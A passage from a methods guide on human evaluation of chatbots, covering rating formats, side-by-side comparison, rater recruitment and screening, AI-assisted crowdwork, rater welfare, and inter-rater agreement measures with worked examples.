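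The table gives two versions of the ICC. Absolute agreement is high only if raters give the same numbers, while consistency ignores constant differences in strictness.

| Design | Readability, absolute agreement | Readability, consistency | Coherence, absolute agreement | Coherence, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point item | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
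| Magnitude estimation, calculated reference | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Santhanam and Shaikh concluded that Likert items were the least reliable. Likert items did have the lowest absolute agreement, but much of the gap arose because some raters scored more strictly than others. On consistency, which ignores differences in strictness, the six-point Likert item matched best-worst scaling for readability and scored slightly higher for coherence. This evidence gives a team little reason to give up Likert items if all its raters score both chatbots.

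Magnitude estimation with a fixed reference had the highest reliability by either measure, but the reference may have created some of that agreement. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which is called anchoring, and Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that it happened here. With the reference fixed at 100, readability and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.1 on the six-point item, so the workers may have agreed with each other partly because they stopped separating the two qualities. Magnitude estimation also took about 43 minutes per worker, ten minutes longer than the six-point item.

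### ACUTE-Eval and side-by-side choice

Side-by-side choice avoids the problem of strictness, because a rater who dislikes all chatbots still has to prefer one. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, developed a well-known version for whole dialogues:

1. The researchers collect conversations with each chatbot.
2. They show a rater one conversation from each of two chatbots, with the users' messages in grey so that the rater concentrates on the chatbots.
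3. The rater answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" There is no option for a tie.
4. The researchers count how often each chatbot wins over many pairs of conversations.

Raters can compare a new chatbot with an old one using stored conversations, so nobody has to chat with the old one again. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced Facebook's BlenderBot, used ACUTE-Eval as its main evaluation.

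The wording of the question affects how often raters agree. Li, Weston and Roller tested 13 wordings on pairs of dialogues with an obvious winner. Agreement was 69.6% when raters were asked which speaker was more boring. It was 86.7% when they were told to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, then asked which was more interesting. Each wording had only about 20 answers, so one person could change the figure by five points.

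ACUTE-Eval's side-by-side choices were more sensitive than Likert scores in some tests and less sensitive in others. In dialogues about topics from Wikipedia, ACUTE-Eval found significant differences in engagingness for eight of ten pairs of chatbots, compared with six for Likert scores. In personal small talk with people, it found them for three of nine pairs, compared with five for Likert scores. When each chatbot talked to a copy of itself instead, ACUTE-Eval found significant differences for all nine pairs, but these self-chats could also mislead. One chatbot ranked fourth of seven in conversations with people but lost to every other chatbot in self-chat, because its dialogues with itself quickly broke down. In the ABC-Eval study, side-by-side choice was the least sensitive method.

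#### From choices to a ranking

The simplest summary is the win rate. If raters prefer A in 60 of 100 pairs, its win rate against B is 60%. To rank more than two chatbots, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength, θ. The probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB).

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C just as often. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for each pair. The model multiplies them to predict odds of 2.25 for A against C, which is a win rate of 69%. It can therefore rank chatbots that raters never compared directly. But it assumes that all the chatbots fit on a single scale from weak to strong. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of strengths can describe the results.

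#### What a preference leaves out

A chatbot could win 60% of side-by-side comparisons whether both chatbots are excellent or both are dangerous. In the headache scenario, if both approve a double dose of painkillers, raters may prefer the one that sounds kinder.

The win rate also doesn't measure the size of a difference. A chatbot that is slightly but noticeably better in every scenario could win 100% of the time, while one that is far better in half the scenarios and slightly worse in the rest would win only 50%.

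### Single turns or whole dialogues?

Raters can judge each reply as it appears or the whole conversation at the end. Smith and colleagues compared five methods. In four of them, crowdworkers either scored one chatbot or chose between two, judging either single replies or whole conversations. In the fifth, they compared self-chats, conversations in which a chatbot talks to itself, side by side and chose between them.

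The team used four versions of BlenderBot to make three comparisons, each between the full version and one that it expected to be worse. The first alternative had no minimum reply length, so its replies were shorter. The second was much smaller, with 90 million parameters instead of 2.7 billion. The third had learned from Reddit posts but had no further training on dialogues. The table shows how often the full version won when raters judged which chatbot they would prefer to talk to:

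| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the model without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between replies | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Yes-or-no score for each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score from 1 to 5 for the whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

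No method was best overall. Side-by-side choice was much better at detecting the difference in length, which is easy to see when two conversations are next to each other. Scores for whole conversations were slightly better at separating the large model from the small one. Choosing between replies worked best when one model had no dialogue training, probably because a reply that makes no sense is most obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation.

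The percentages are not perfectly comparable. When raters chose between replies, the team counted the chatbot that won more replies as the winner of the whole conversation, which exaggerates its lead. Without this step, the 93% would be 82%, still the highest in its column. A higher win rate for the full version also counts as a better result here, although nobody had independent evidence of how much better that version was. The explanations for the pattern are guesses, because there were only three pairs of chatbots.

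Judging replies one by one can give odd results at the start of a conversation. Raters preferred the full version's first reply to the smaller model's only 26% of the time, apparently because the full version said "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Smith and colleagues left out the opening replies for this reason.

In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers saw replies from one, two or four models at each turn. When they saw only one reply at a time, they accepted between 83% and 94%, and the smallest model ranked first, which contradicted the results of the other designs. Some workers may have accepted everything, which is hard to detect when there is no other reply to compare.

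Forcing workers to choose between two replies reduced the number of turns needed to compare models. The team calculated that detecting a 10-point difference in win rate took 196 turns with a forced choice and 667 when workers could accept both replies or neither. But a forced choice may exaggerate small differences. One pair of models was 24 points apart with a forced choice and only 6 points apart when workers could accept both or neither. Letting workers reject both replies also showed how often both were bad, which restores some of the information about absolute quality that a forced choice loses. Workers selected the first reply 55% of the time and the second 49%, so researchers should show each model's reply first equally often.

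### Evidence from newer chatbots

The chatbots in these comparisons are obsolete too, so the results may not carry over to current models. Studies of newer models have used side-by-side choice on a much larger scale, but they don't repeat the comparison between methods.

In the largest of them, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each participant sent the same messages to two models and chose a winner or a tie on five dimensions. Ties made up only 10% of the overall judgments but 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. People chose their own topics, often sports or cooking, so many conversations probably gave them nothing to judge on that dimension, though the models may also have been equally safe. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* recommends special scenarios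 for judging such qualities.

They used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model in which wins for A, ties and wins for B have probabilities in the ratio e^η : ν : e^−η. Here η is A's advantage and ν is the tendency to tie. If η is 0.3 and ν is 0.22, A wins 58% of comparisons, loses 32% and ties the rest. If η is still 0.3 but ν is 3.7, A wins 23%, loses 13% and ties 64%. Far fewer comparisons then have a winner, so the study with the higher ν needs many more of them to detect the same advantage.

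A finer preference scale can record how strongly a rater prefers one reply to another, but it doesn't establish whether either reply was good enough. In *HEART* (2026), a study of emotional support, 15 people used a five-point preference scale to compare replies from 16 models and from humans.

Side-by-side choice may also make irrelevant features more influential. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested AI judges on answers with added features that the judges liked but that did not make the answers better. The additions reversed about 35% of side-by-side preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. Human raters may be harder to mislead this way, but in the length comparison by Smith and colleagues, the method that detects length best would be the most misleading if users don't benefit from longer replies.

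### Which format suits which question?

A team deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough to release needs absolute judgments. If raters mark each conversation as safe or unsafe, using a clear definition of "unsafe", the team can compare the rate of unsafe conversations with a limit set in advance. Side-by-side choices don't provide this rate, and the many ties on safety suggest that they may not show which chatbot is safer in ordinary conversations either.

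Side-by-side choice is often worth trying first when testing whether a new version is slightly better than the old one. The evidence that it detects small differences better than rating scales is mixed, so a small pilot with both formats is safer than assuming it will. Raters should be able to declare a tie, and they should judge whole conversations if the versions are expected to differ in memory or repetition.

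Sliders with standardised scores are most useful when many raters each score a small, random share of the conversations. The team should also publish the raw averages so readers can see the absolute level. In the two-chatbot study, three raters score everything, so the five-point coherence rubric and the safety flag are good choices. If A and B have similar coherence scores, the raters can compare the two conversations side by side for each of the 100 scenarios.

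## Who should the raters be, and how are they recruited, trained and checked?

The right raters depend on the question. Almost any attentive adult can tell whether a chatbot contradicts itself, but judging advice about painkillers takes medical knowledge, and only the person who had a conversation knows whether it helped. Most studies draw their raters from one of five groups:

| Raters | Good for | Likely bias |
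|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks on an online platform | Many ratings within days, from people of varied ages and backgrounds | They earn more by working faster, so some read carelessly. |
| Students | Affordable ratings from people whom the team can train in person | They are mostly young and educated, and may want to please the researchers. |
| The authors and their colleagues | Pilot studies and definitions that are hard to explain | They know which result the team hopes for and may recognise their own chatbot. |
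| Domain experts, such as doctors | Errors and dangers that other people miss | They may overlook what confuses or annoys ordinary users. |
| The chatbot's own users | Whether a conversation was useful or pleasant | They chose to use the chatbot and may not notice its false statements. |

The three raters in the two-chatbot study score both coherence and safety, so they need enough medical knowledge to recognise a dangerous dose. If the team can't afford three raters with that knowledge, it could use lay raters and pay a pharmacist to answer just the safety question for the medical scenarios.

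### Participants and outsiders

Raters can be participants, who rate a conversation they had themselves, or outsiders, who only read the transcript. Participants know what they wanted and how they felt about the replies, which outsiders have to guess. But outsiders can reread earlier turns, and several of them can rate the same conversation, so the team can measure agreement.

Finch and colleagues cite two reports on the Alexa Prize that seem to differ on how well Amazon employees' ratings match users' ratings. In one, employees' average scores for 15 chatbots correlated with users' average scores at 0.93. The other mentions low agreement but gives no figures. Both can be true, because averages over many conversations hide disagreements about single ones.

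### Four groups judge the same chatbots

To test how much the choice of raters matters, Finch and colleagues gave the 400 ABC-Eval conversations to four groups: the 46 students who had held the conversations, eight other students from the same university, 32 crowdworkers with good records, and three chatbot developers who had not built any of the four chatbots. All four groups used the same instructions to rate conversations from 1 to 5 on Finch and Choi's eight labels and to compare conversations side by side. The outside students rated only 228 conversations and the developers 177. Few students were interested in rating other people's conversations, probably because talking to a chatbot is more fun.

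The groups often disagreed about individual conversations. Krippendorff's alpha between two groups rarely exceeded 0.5, and for overall quality it was 0.23 between the participants and the crowdworkers. But alpha was only 0.29 among the crowdworkers themselves, so much of this disagreement was between individuals rather than between groups.

Finch and colleagues then checked whether the groups saw similar differences between the chatbots. For the 1-to-5 ratings, they used Cohen's d, an effect size equal to the gap between two chatbots' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If chatbot A averages 3.8, chatbot B averages 3.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.5. If another group's ratings give a d of 0.3 for the same chatbots, the two groups differ by 0.2. They averaged these differences over all six pairs of chatbots, and used a similar measure, Cohen's h, for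 the side-by-side choices.

With the developers left out, the groups' 1-to-5 ratings rarely differed by more than 0.2. Side-by-side choices varied more from group to group, so Finch and colleagues recommend ratings as the more stable method. The table shows how large a difference each group saw between two chatbots on average:

| Label and format | Participants | Outside students | Crowdworkers | Developers |
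|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, 1 to 5 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Quality, side by side | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Consistency, 1 to 5 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Informativeness, 1 to 5 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Grammaticality, 1 to 5 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 1.10 |

All four groups saw similar differences in quality when they gave ratings, but not when they chose side by side. The comparison between the two formats is approximate because Cohen's d and h are not on exactly the same scale.

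The developers saw much larger differences in grammar and informativeness than anyone else. Experience may have made them more sensitive to these differences, but three developers are too few to separate the effect of expertise from personal habits. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what lay people think of a chatbot.

Participants saw little difference in consistency, perhaps because people don't check each reply against earlier ones during a conversation. Outside raters therefore seem the better choice for finding contradictions, but the participant's reaction matters more for engagingness.

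### What outsiders can judge reliably

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had outsiders rate 200 dialogues on a much longer list of qualities. In each dialogue, one person recommended films to another. Crowdworkers from the platform Prolific read ten dialogues each and, for each one, imagined being the person who wanted a film and rated 18 statements from 1 to 5. After exclusions, 1,053 completed questionnaires from 117 people remained, about five per dialogue.

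The table shows the reliability of some of the 18 dimensions, on a measure similar to the ICC:

| Dimension | One rater | Average of about five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the recommendations | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Interaction adequacy | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

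Müller and colleagues call reliability values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.75 good. Even with five raters, reliability was moderate for fifteen dimensions, poor for interaction adequacy, rapport and humanness, and good for none. A single outsider's score was unreliable for every dimension.

The result for humanness may not apply to chatbots. Both speakers in these dialogues were people, so the dialogues probably differed little in how human they seemed. Reliability is low when the dialogues being rated are so similar, even if raters judge them well.

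Müller and colleagues also report a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 dimensions under a simpler model that leaves out who gave each rating. They attribute the zeros to differences in strictness between raters. That explanation is doubtful, because such differences already count as noise in the table's figures for one rater. The zeros may come from how the simpler model was fitted.

Scores on thirteen of the dimensions fell into three closely related groups. One group contained satisfaction, trust, and the intentions to use and to buy, which suggests a halo effect. Asking outsiders all 18 questions therefore adds less information than it seems to. Agreement among outsiders also doesn't show that they correctly judged how satisfied the person looking for a film was.

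### From recruitment to the first rating

Screening begins with requirements such as fluent English or a medical licence. Platforms also let researchers select workers by approval rate, the share of their past work that clients accepted, but a high rate is weak evidence of careful work if clients accept nearly everything. A short test with the study's rubric is more informative. It should use clear cases, because a test on disputed ones would select people who share the researchers' opinions.

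The raters then read guidelines that define each dimension and give the anchors and a few examples. Next, they rate practice items and get feedback. In the two-chatbot study, a rater might give 4 to a conversation in which the chatbot keeps forgetting that the tenant has no heating. The feedback would explain that the request depends on this fact, so the score under the rubric should be 2.

The trial of the rubric can also serve as a calibration session, in which all three raters score the same conversations separately and then discuss their differences. For example, one rater may have counted a repeated question as a slip, while another took it as a polite confirmation. The results should exclude these conversations, and the raters should stop discussing scores once the main study begins. Otherwise, their agreement will no longer reflect independent judgments.

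Training has a drawback when the question calls for judgment. Raters who learn the team's idea of "unsafe" will agree more often, but they may also stop flagging harms the team did not think of. Feedback on safety ratings should therefore focus on how to read the question and leave borderline cases to the raters' judgment.

During the main study, the team hides which chatbot wrote which replies by removing the chatbots' names, including any mentioned in the replies, and showing all conversations in the same layout. It also shuffles the order for each rater but keeps the two conversations on the same scenario apart, so that raters score each one by the rubric rather than against the other.

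### Attention checks and control items

An attention check is an instruction hidden among the questions, such as "choose 'strongly agree' here". Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale has a 1 in 5 chance of passing one check and a 1 in 25 chance of passing two.

A control item is a conversation with a known answer. Müller and colleagues included one incoherent dialogue among each worker's ten and removed anyone who didn't notice that it was worse. Using this control, two attention checks and a screen for implausible completion times, they excluded seven of 124 people.

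Control items are especially useful for safety questions. If nearly all the conversations are safe, a rater who marks every one safe without reading will look accurate and agree with almost everyone. One conversation in which the chatbot plainly recommends a dangerous dose would expose this rater. The danger has to be obvious, though, or raters will fail the check over an honest difference of opinion.

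### Why exclusion rules must come first

Removing careless raters improves the data, but choosing whom to remove after seeing the results can produce a false difference between chatbots. Suppose six crowdworkers score chatbots A and B, and A's average lead for each worker is 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.4 points. Overall, the chatbots are tied. The team hoped A would win, so it checks only the workers who preferred B, finds that the last two worked quickly, and excludes them. A now leads by (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.1) / 4 = 0.175 points. Some of the workers who preferred A may have been just as quick.

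The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat, for example if a team tries minimum working times of two, three and four minutes and keeps the one that gives the clearest result. Excluding raters because they disagree with the majority is also risky, since it automatically raises agreement and may remove the only rater who recognised a danger.

The team should write down its rules for excluding raters before collecting any ratings, for example "we exclude anyone who fails both attention checks or rates the scrambled conversation above 2". It should also publish how many raters it excluded and the results with and without them.

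### Crowdworkers who let AI answer

Attention checks and scrambled conversations catch raters who don't read the text, but a language model can pass most of them. If crowdworkers paste the conversations into a chatbot and copy its scores, the team has paid for human ratings it didn't get.

The best evidence on how often workers use AI in online studies comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026). It compared chat histories donated by weekly ChatGPT users on a research platform with 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, they used it in only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate may be higher, because the histories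 do not cover other chatbots and people with more to hide may not have donated theirs.

A rate of 1% is reassuring for a survey of thousands, but less so for a study with three raters, where one heavy AI user would supply a third of the data. The workers were almost always paid for AI-assisted submissions, even when the instructions prohibited AI, so they risked little by using it.

Two studies found far more apparent AI use among participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older crowdwork platform, than on the alternatives. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk and Prolific in mid-2025. They flagged 83.7% of participants on MTurk and 8% on Prolific for probable AI use, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which about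 16% of responses from MTurk looked machine-written, compared with under 1% from 12 companies. Prolific funded that study and has not let outside researchers test the detector. The two teams used different methods, so the true rate on MTurk is uncertain.

#### Which signs give it away?

Xu and Malkin found that copying and pasting was the most useful sign of AI use. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted at least as often as there were open questions, and people who admitted using AI. Simple questions also helped. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the flagged participants wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". But they had no independent proof of who had used AI, so they could not calculate how often these signs were wrong.

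Fast work is a less dependable sign of AI use than many researchers think. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of them named unusually fast work as a clue. But Xu and Malkin's flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

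Preventing AI use is also difficult. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and another 14% lacked keystroke data, perhaps because participants had tampered with the page. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labelled texts with pasting disabled and several bot checks. Even so, AI models agreed with human coders more than the crowdworkers did. Careless human work is therefore a problem even when researchers take precautions against AI. Mercer (2026) concludes in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that no single method reliably solves the problem of false respondents.

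#### Detecting AI in ratings

Most detectors analyse writing style, so they don't help when the answer is a number from 1 to 5. Half of the assisted submissions that Guntuku found involved answers from a fixed range, which the platform's detector did not cover.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check for LLM-generated ratings that doesn't require raters to write any text. The team has a language model rate the conversations, then looks at those that received the same score. Careful raters will still see differences among these conversations and partly agree about which are better.

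Suppose the model gives 40 conversations a 4, and two careful raters each give half of them a 4 and half a 3. The raters agree on 70% of the conversations. One rater's score for one conversation would match the other's score for a different conversation only 50% of the time, by chance. The difference, 0.2, is evidence of human judgment that the model's score does not explain. A worker who copied the model would give all 40 a 4 and so agree with a careful rater 50% of the time in both comparisons, a difference of 0.

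In tests with simulated cheats, the method identified workers who copied a model's answers or clicked at random more reliably than the alternatives did. It is much less reliable at catching people who form their own opinion and then adjust it to match the model's. It also assumes that the team's model gives scores similar to those of the model the worker used. A team that needs only three raters can avoid most of these difficulties by hiring people it knows and supervising their sessions.

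### Pay and harmful content

Researchers should base pay on how long the work takes in a pilot, including reading the instructions and practising. Müller and colleagues paid £3.75 for a task with a median time of 23 minutes, or about £9.80 an hour. Half of the participants took longer and so earned less per hour, a common problem with fixed payments.

People who rate AI output for a living often wait for tasks without pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for waiting. Adding three unpaid hours to the week would reduce the median wage to $435/32, or about $13.60 an hour. The survey is also relevant to data quality, since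 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

In June 2026, the International Labour Organisation adopted a convention on platform work. The convention covers pay and occupational health, and it applies to online work by the self-employed. It binds only the countries that ratify it (Eurofound, 2026).

Safety studies can also expose raters to descriptions of suicide, abuse or violence. The closest large body of evidence concerns content moderators, who review such material for online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 moderators outside the US and a smaller group in the US. In both samples, about 26% scored above the threshold for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% scored above the threshold for probable depression. The US moderators had more severe post-traumatic symptoms than data labellers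 and technical support staff. Moderators who thought their workplace cared little about wellbeing tended to be more depressed.

These figures probably overstate the risk of a typical rating study, because moderators may see hundreds of graphic images and videos a day. Participants who provoke a chatbot into harmful replies may face a different strain from people who only read the replies. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that these participants play a role and help create the disturbing conversation.

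Raters often don't know what they are about to read. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (*Locating Risk*, 2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowdwork with sensitive content and found no shared standard for warnings. The designers relied on their own judgment of what was harmful and often learned of a problem only from workers' reactions afterwards. Many also feared that warnings would make the data worse.

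For the two-chatbot study, the team would warn people about conversations involving medical emergencies and self-harm before they accept the job. Raters should be able to skip a conversation or leave without losing pay for completed work, and the team can limit the number of distressing conversations per session. If the most sensitive raters leave, those who remain may flag fewer dangers, so the team should record skipped conversations and have other qualified raters score them.

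## How is agreement among raters calculated?

The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. With three or more raters, it is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all items. The figure is easy to understand, but it can be high even when raters don't judge the conversations in the same way.

*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of University of York lecture notes, illustrates the problem with an invented example. Observer A answers yes in 20 of 100 cases. Observer B answers yes in 10 of those 20 cases and in 10 others. Observer C always answers no, and observer D answers yes in 20 cases regardless of A's answers.

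| Compared with A | Both yes | Both no | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 70 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| C | 0 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| D | 4 | 64 | 68% | 68% | 0 |

B and C have the same percentage agreement with A, although C could have answered without looking at a single case. To correct for this, most agreement measures use a formula that Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, write as

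corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that raters could achieve beyond chance. For A and B, the result is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

The correction also matters when comparing scales with different numbers of categories. If all categories are equally common, two raters who guess agree 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question but only 20% of the time on a five-point scale. An agreement of 70% therefore corresponds to a corrected value of 0.40 for the yes-or-no question and 0.63 for the five-point scale. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) consider percentage agreement flawed in nearly every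 important respect, partly for this reason.

### Fleiss' kappa step by step

In 1971, the statistician Joseph Fleiss published a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters. According to R Documentation's *Frequency of assignment of patients to diagnostic categories*, his data came from six psychiatrists who sorted 30 patients into five diagnostic categories. The same calculation works for three raters who sort six dialogues into low, middle and high quality:

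| Dialogue | Low | Middle | High | Pairs of raters who agree, of 3 | Agreement, P_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 6 | 11 of 18 | |

The first step is to calculate the agreement on each item. K raters form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. If n_ij raters put item i in category j, then n_ij(n_ij − 1)/2 of those pairs agree on that category. We add up the agreeing pairs over all categories and divide by the total number of pairs. The halves cancel, which leaves

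P_i = [sum over categories of n_ij(n_ij − 1)] / [K(K − 1)].

For dialogue 2, the agreement among raters is (0 × −1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 1) / (3 × 2) = 2/6, or 0.333. The observed agreement is the average over all six dialogues, (1 + 0.333 + 1 + 0.333 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 0.611.

Next comes the agreement expected by chance. Of the 18 ratings, 5 are low, 7 are middle and 6 are high. If every rating were a random draw with these shares, two ratings of a dialogue would both be low with probability (5/18)², and likewise for the other categories. The expected agreement is the sum of the squared shares:

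P_e = (5/18)² + (7/18)² + (6/18)² = 0.340.

Finally, kappa = (0.611 − 0.340) / (1 − 0.340) = 0.41. The raters achieved 41% of the agreement possible beyond chance, which does not mean they agreed on 41% of the dialogues. Papers often describe such values with labels like "moderate", but these labels are only conventions.

### What Fleiss' kappa assumes

Fleiss' kappa uses only the number of ratings in each category, not who gave them. Different people can therefore rate different items, as the rotating clinicians did in the suicide-risk study.

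Cohen's kappa, an older measure for two raters, calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, whereas Fleiss' kappa pools all the ratings regardless of who gave them. Gwet (2020) points out in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that Fleiss' kappa with two raters therefore equals another measure, Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

The difference between Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa matters when one rater flags conversations more readily than the other. Suppose rater 1 flags 30 of 100 conversations as unsafe, and rater 2 flags the same 30 plus 40 more. They agree on 60 conversations. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so kappa is 0.18/0.58, or 0.31. For Fleiss' kappa, chance agreement is 0.50 because half of all the answers are flags, so kappa is 0.20. If both raters had flagged 50 conversations and still agreed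 on 60, both measures would be 0.20. Cohen's kappa is higher for the original two raters because they differ in how readily they flag. Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a reason not to use Cohen's kappa to measure reliability.

Fleiss' kappa also requires the same number of ratings for every item, so researchers usually drop items with a missing rating. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated the effect of this with 100 items and five or ten raters. When half the ratings were missing at random, Fleiss' kappa was about a quarter too low. With five raters, only about three of the 100 items would have kept all their ratings.

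Fleiss' kappa assumes that the categories have no order, which is its most troublesome assumption for chatbot studies. On a five-point scale, it treats ratings of 4 and 5 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 5. If we swapped the middle and high columns in the six-dialogue example, dialogue 4 would have one low and two high ratings instead of one low and two middle ones. The raters would then be further apart, but kappa would still be 0.41.

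### Weighted kappa

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version of his measure that gives partial credit for near agreement. Each possible pair of scores has a weight that says how serious the disagreement is. Then

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance).

Linear weights equal the number of steps between two scores, and quadratic weights equal the square of that number. On a five-point scale, scores of 4 and 5 have a weight of 1 either way. Scores of 1 and 5 have a linear weight of 4 and a quadratic weight of 16.

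The York lecture notes apply these weights to a doctor's and a health visitor's ratings of the physical health of 366 patients. Each rated every patient as poor, fair, good or excellent, and they chose the same category for 44% of patients. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories, so ordinary kappa made the ratings look less reliable than they were. But a researcher who tried all three could publish only the highest kappa, so the team should choose its weights before collecting ratings and state them in the paper.

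Standard weighted kappa measures agreement between two raters. With three raters, a team can calculate it for each pair and report the average, or use a measure designed for more than two raters.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with ordered or unordered scores, and with missing ratings. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e.

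D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole table, regardless of item. The researcher chooses a distance function to suit the scale. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives several, including these three:

- For nominal data, meaning unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they don't.
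- For interval data, whose steps are equally large, it is the squared difference between the scores.
- For ordinal data, it depends on how many ratings lie between the two scores. We count all the ratings in the categories between them and half of those in the two categories themselves, then square the result.

The interval version of alpha, which squares the distance between ratings, is the easiest to calculate by hand. Suppose low, middle and high in the six-dialogue example count as 1, 2 and 3. Of the 18 pairs of ratings within dialogues, 11 agree, six are one step apart and one is two steps apart, so the observed disagreement is (6 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 18 = 0.556. The 18 ratings in the whole table form 153 pairs, of which 77 are one step apart and 30 are two steps apart, so the expected disagreement is (77 × 1 + 30 × 4) / 153 = 1.288. Alpha is 1 − 0.556/1.288 = 0.57.

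If we swap the middle and high columns, alpha drops to 0.36, while Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.41. On the original table, ordinal alpha is also 0.57 and nominal alpha is 0.44. Nominal alpha is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because it corrects for small samples. In the simulations by Zapf and colleagues, which had at least 50 items, these two measures were practically identical.

The ordinal distance doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but it depends on how often raters used each score. If hardly anyone gave a 2 or a 3, the distance between those scores is small, even if the rubric describes a serious difference between them.

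The choice of distance function can change the conclusion. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists rate 50 breast cancer samples, using ten ordered levels for one feature, the rate of cell growth. Alpha for this feature was 0.20 when the researchers treated the levels as unordered and 0.81 when they treated them as ordered, because the pathologists seldom chose the same level but were usually close.

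Alpha uses every item that has at least two ratings. In the simulation with half the ratings missing, its average error was below 1%. This result applies to ratings missing by chance. If raters skip the most disturbing conversations, the remaining ratings may agree more or less than the missing ones would have.

### The intraclass correlation

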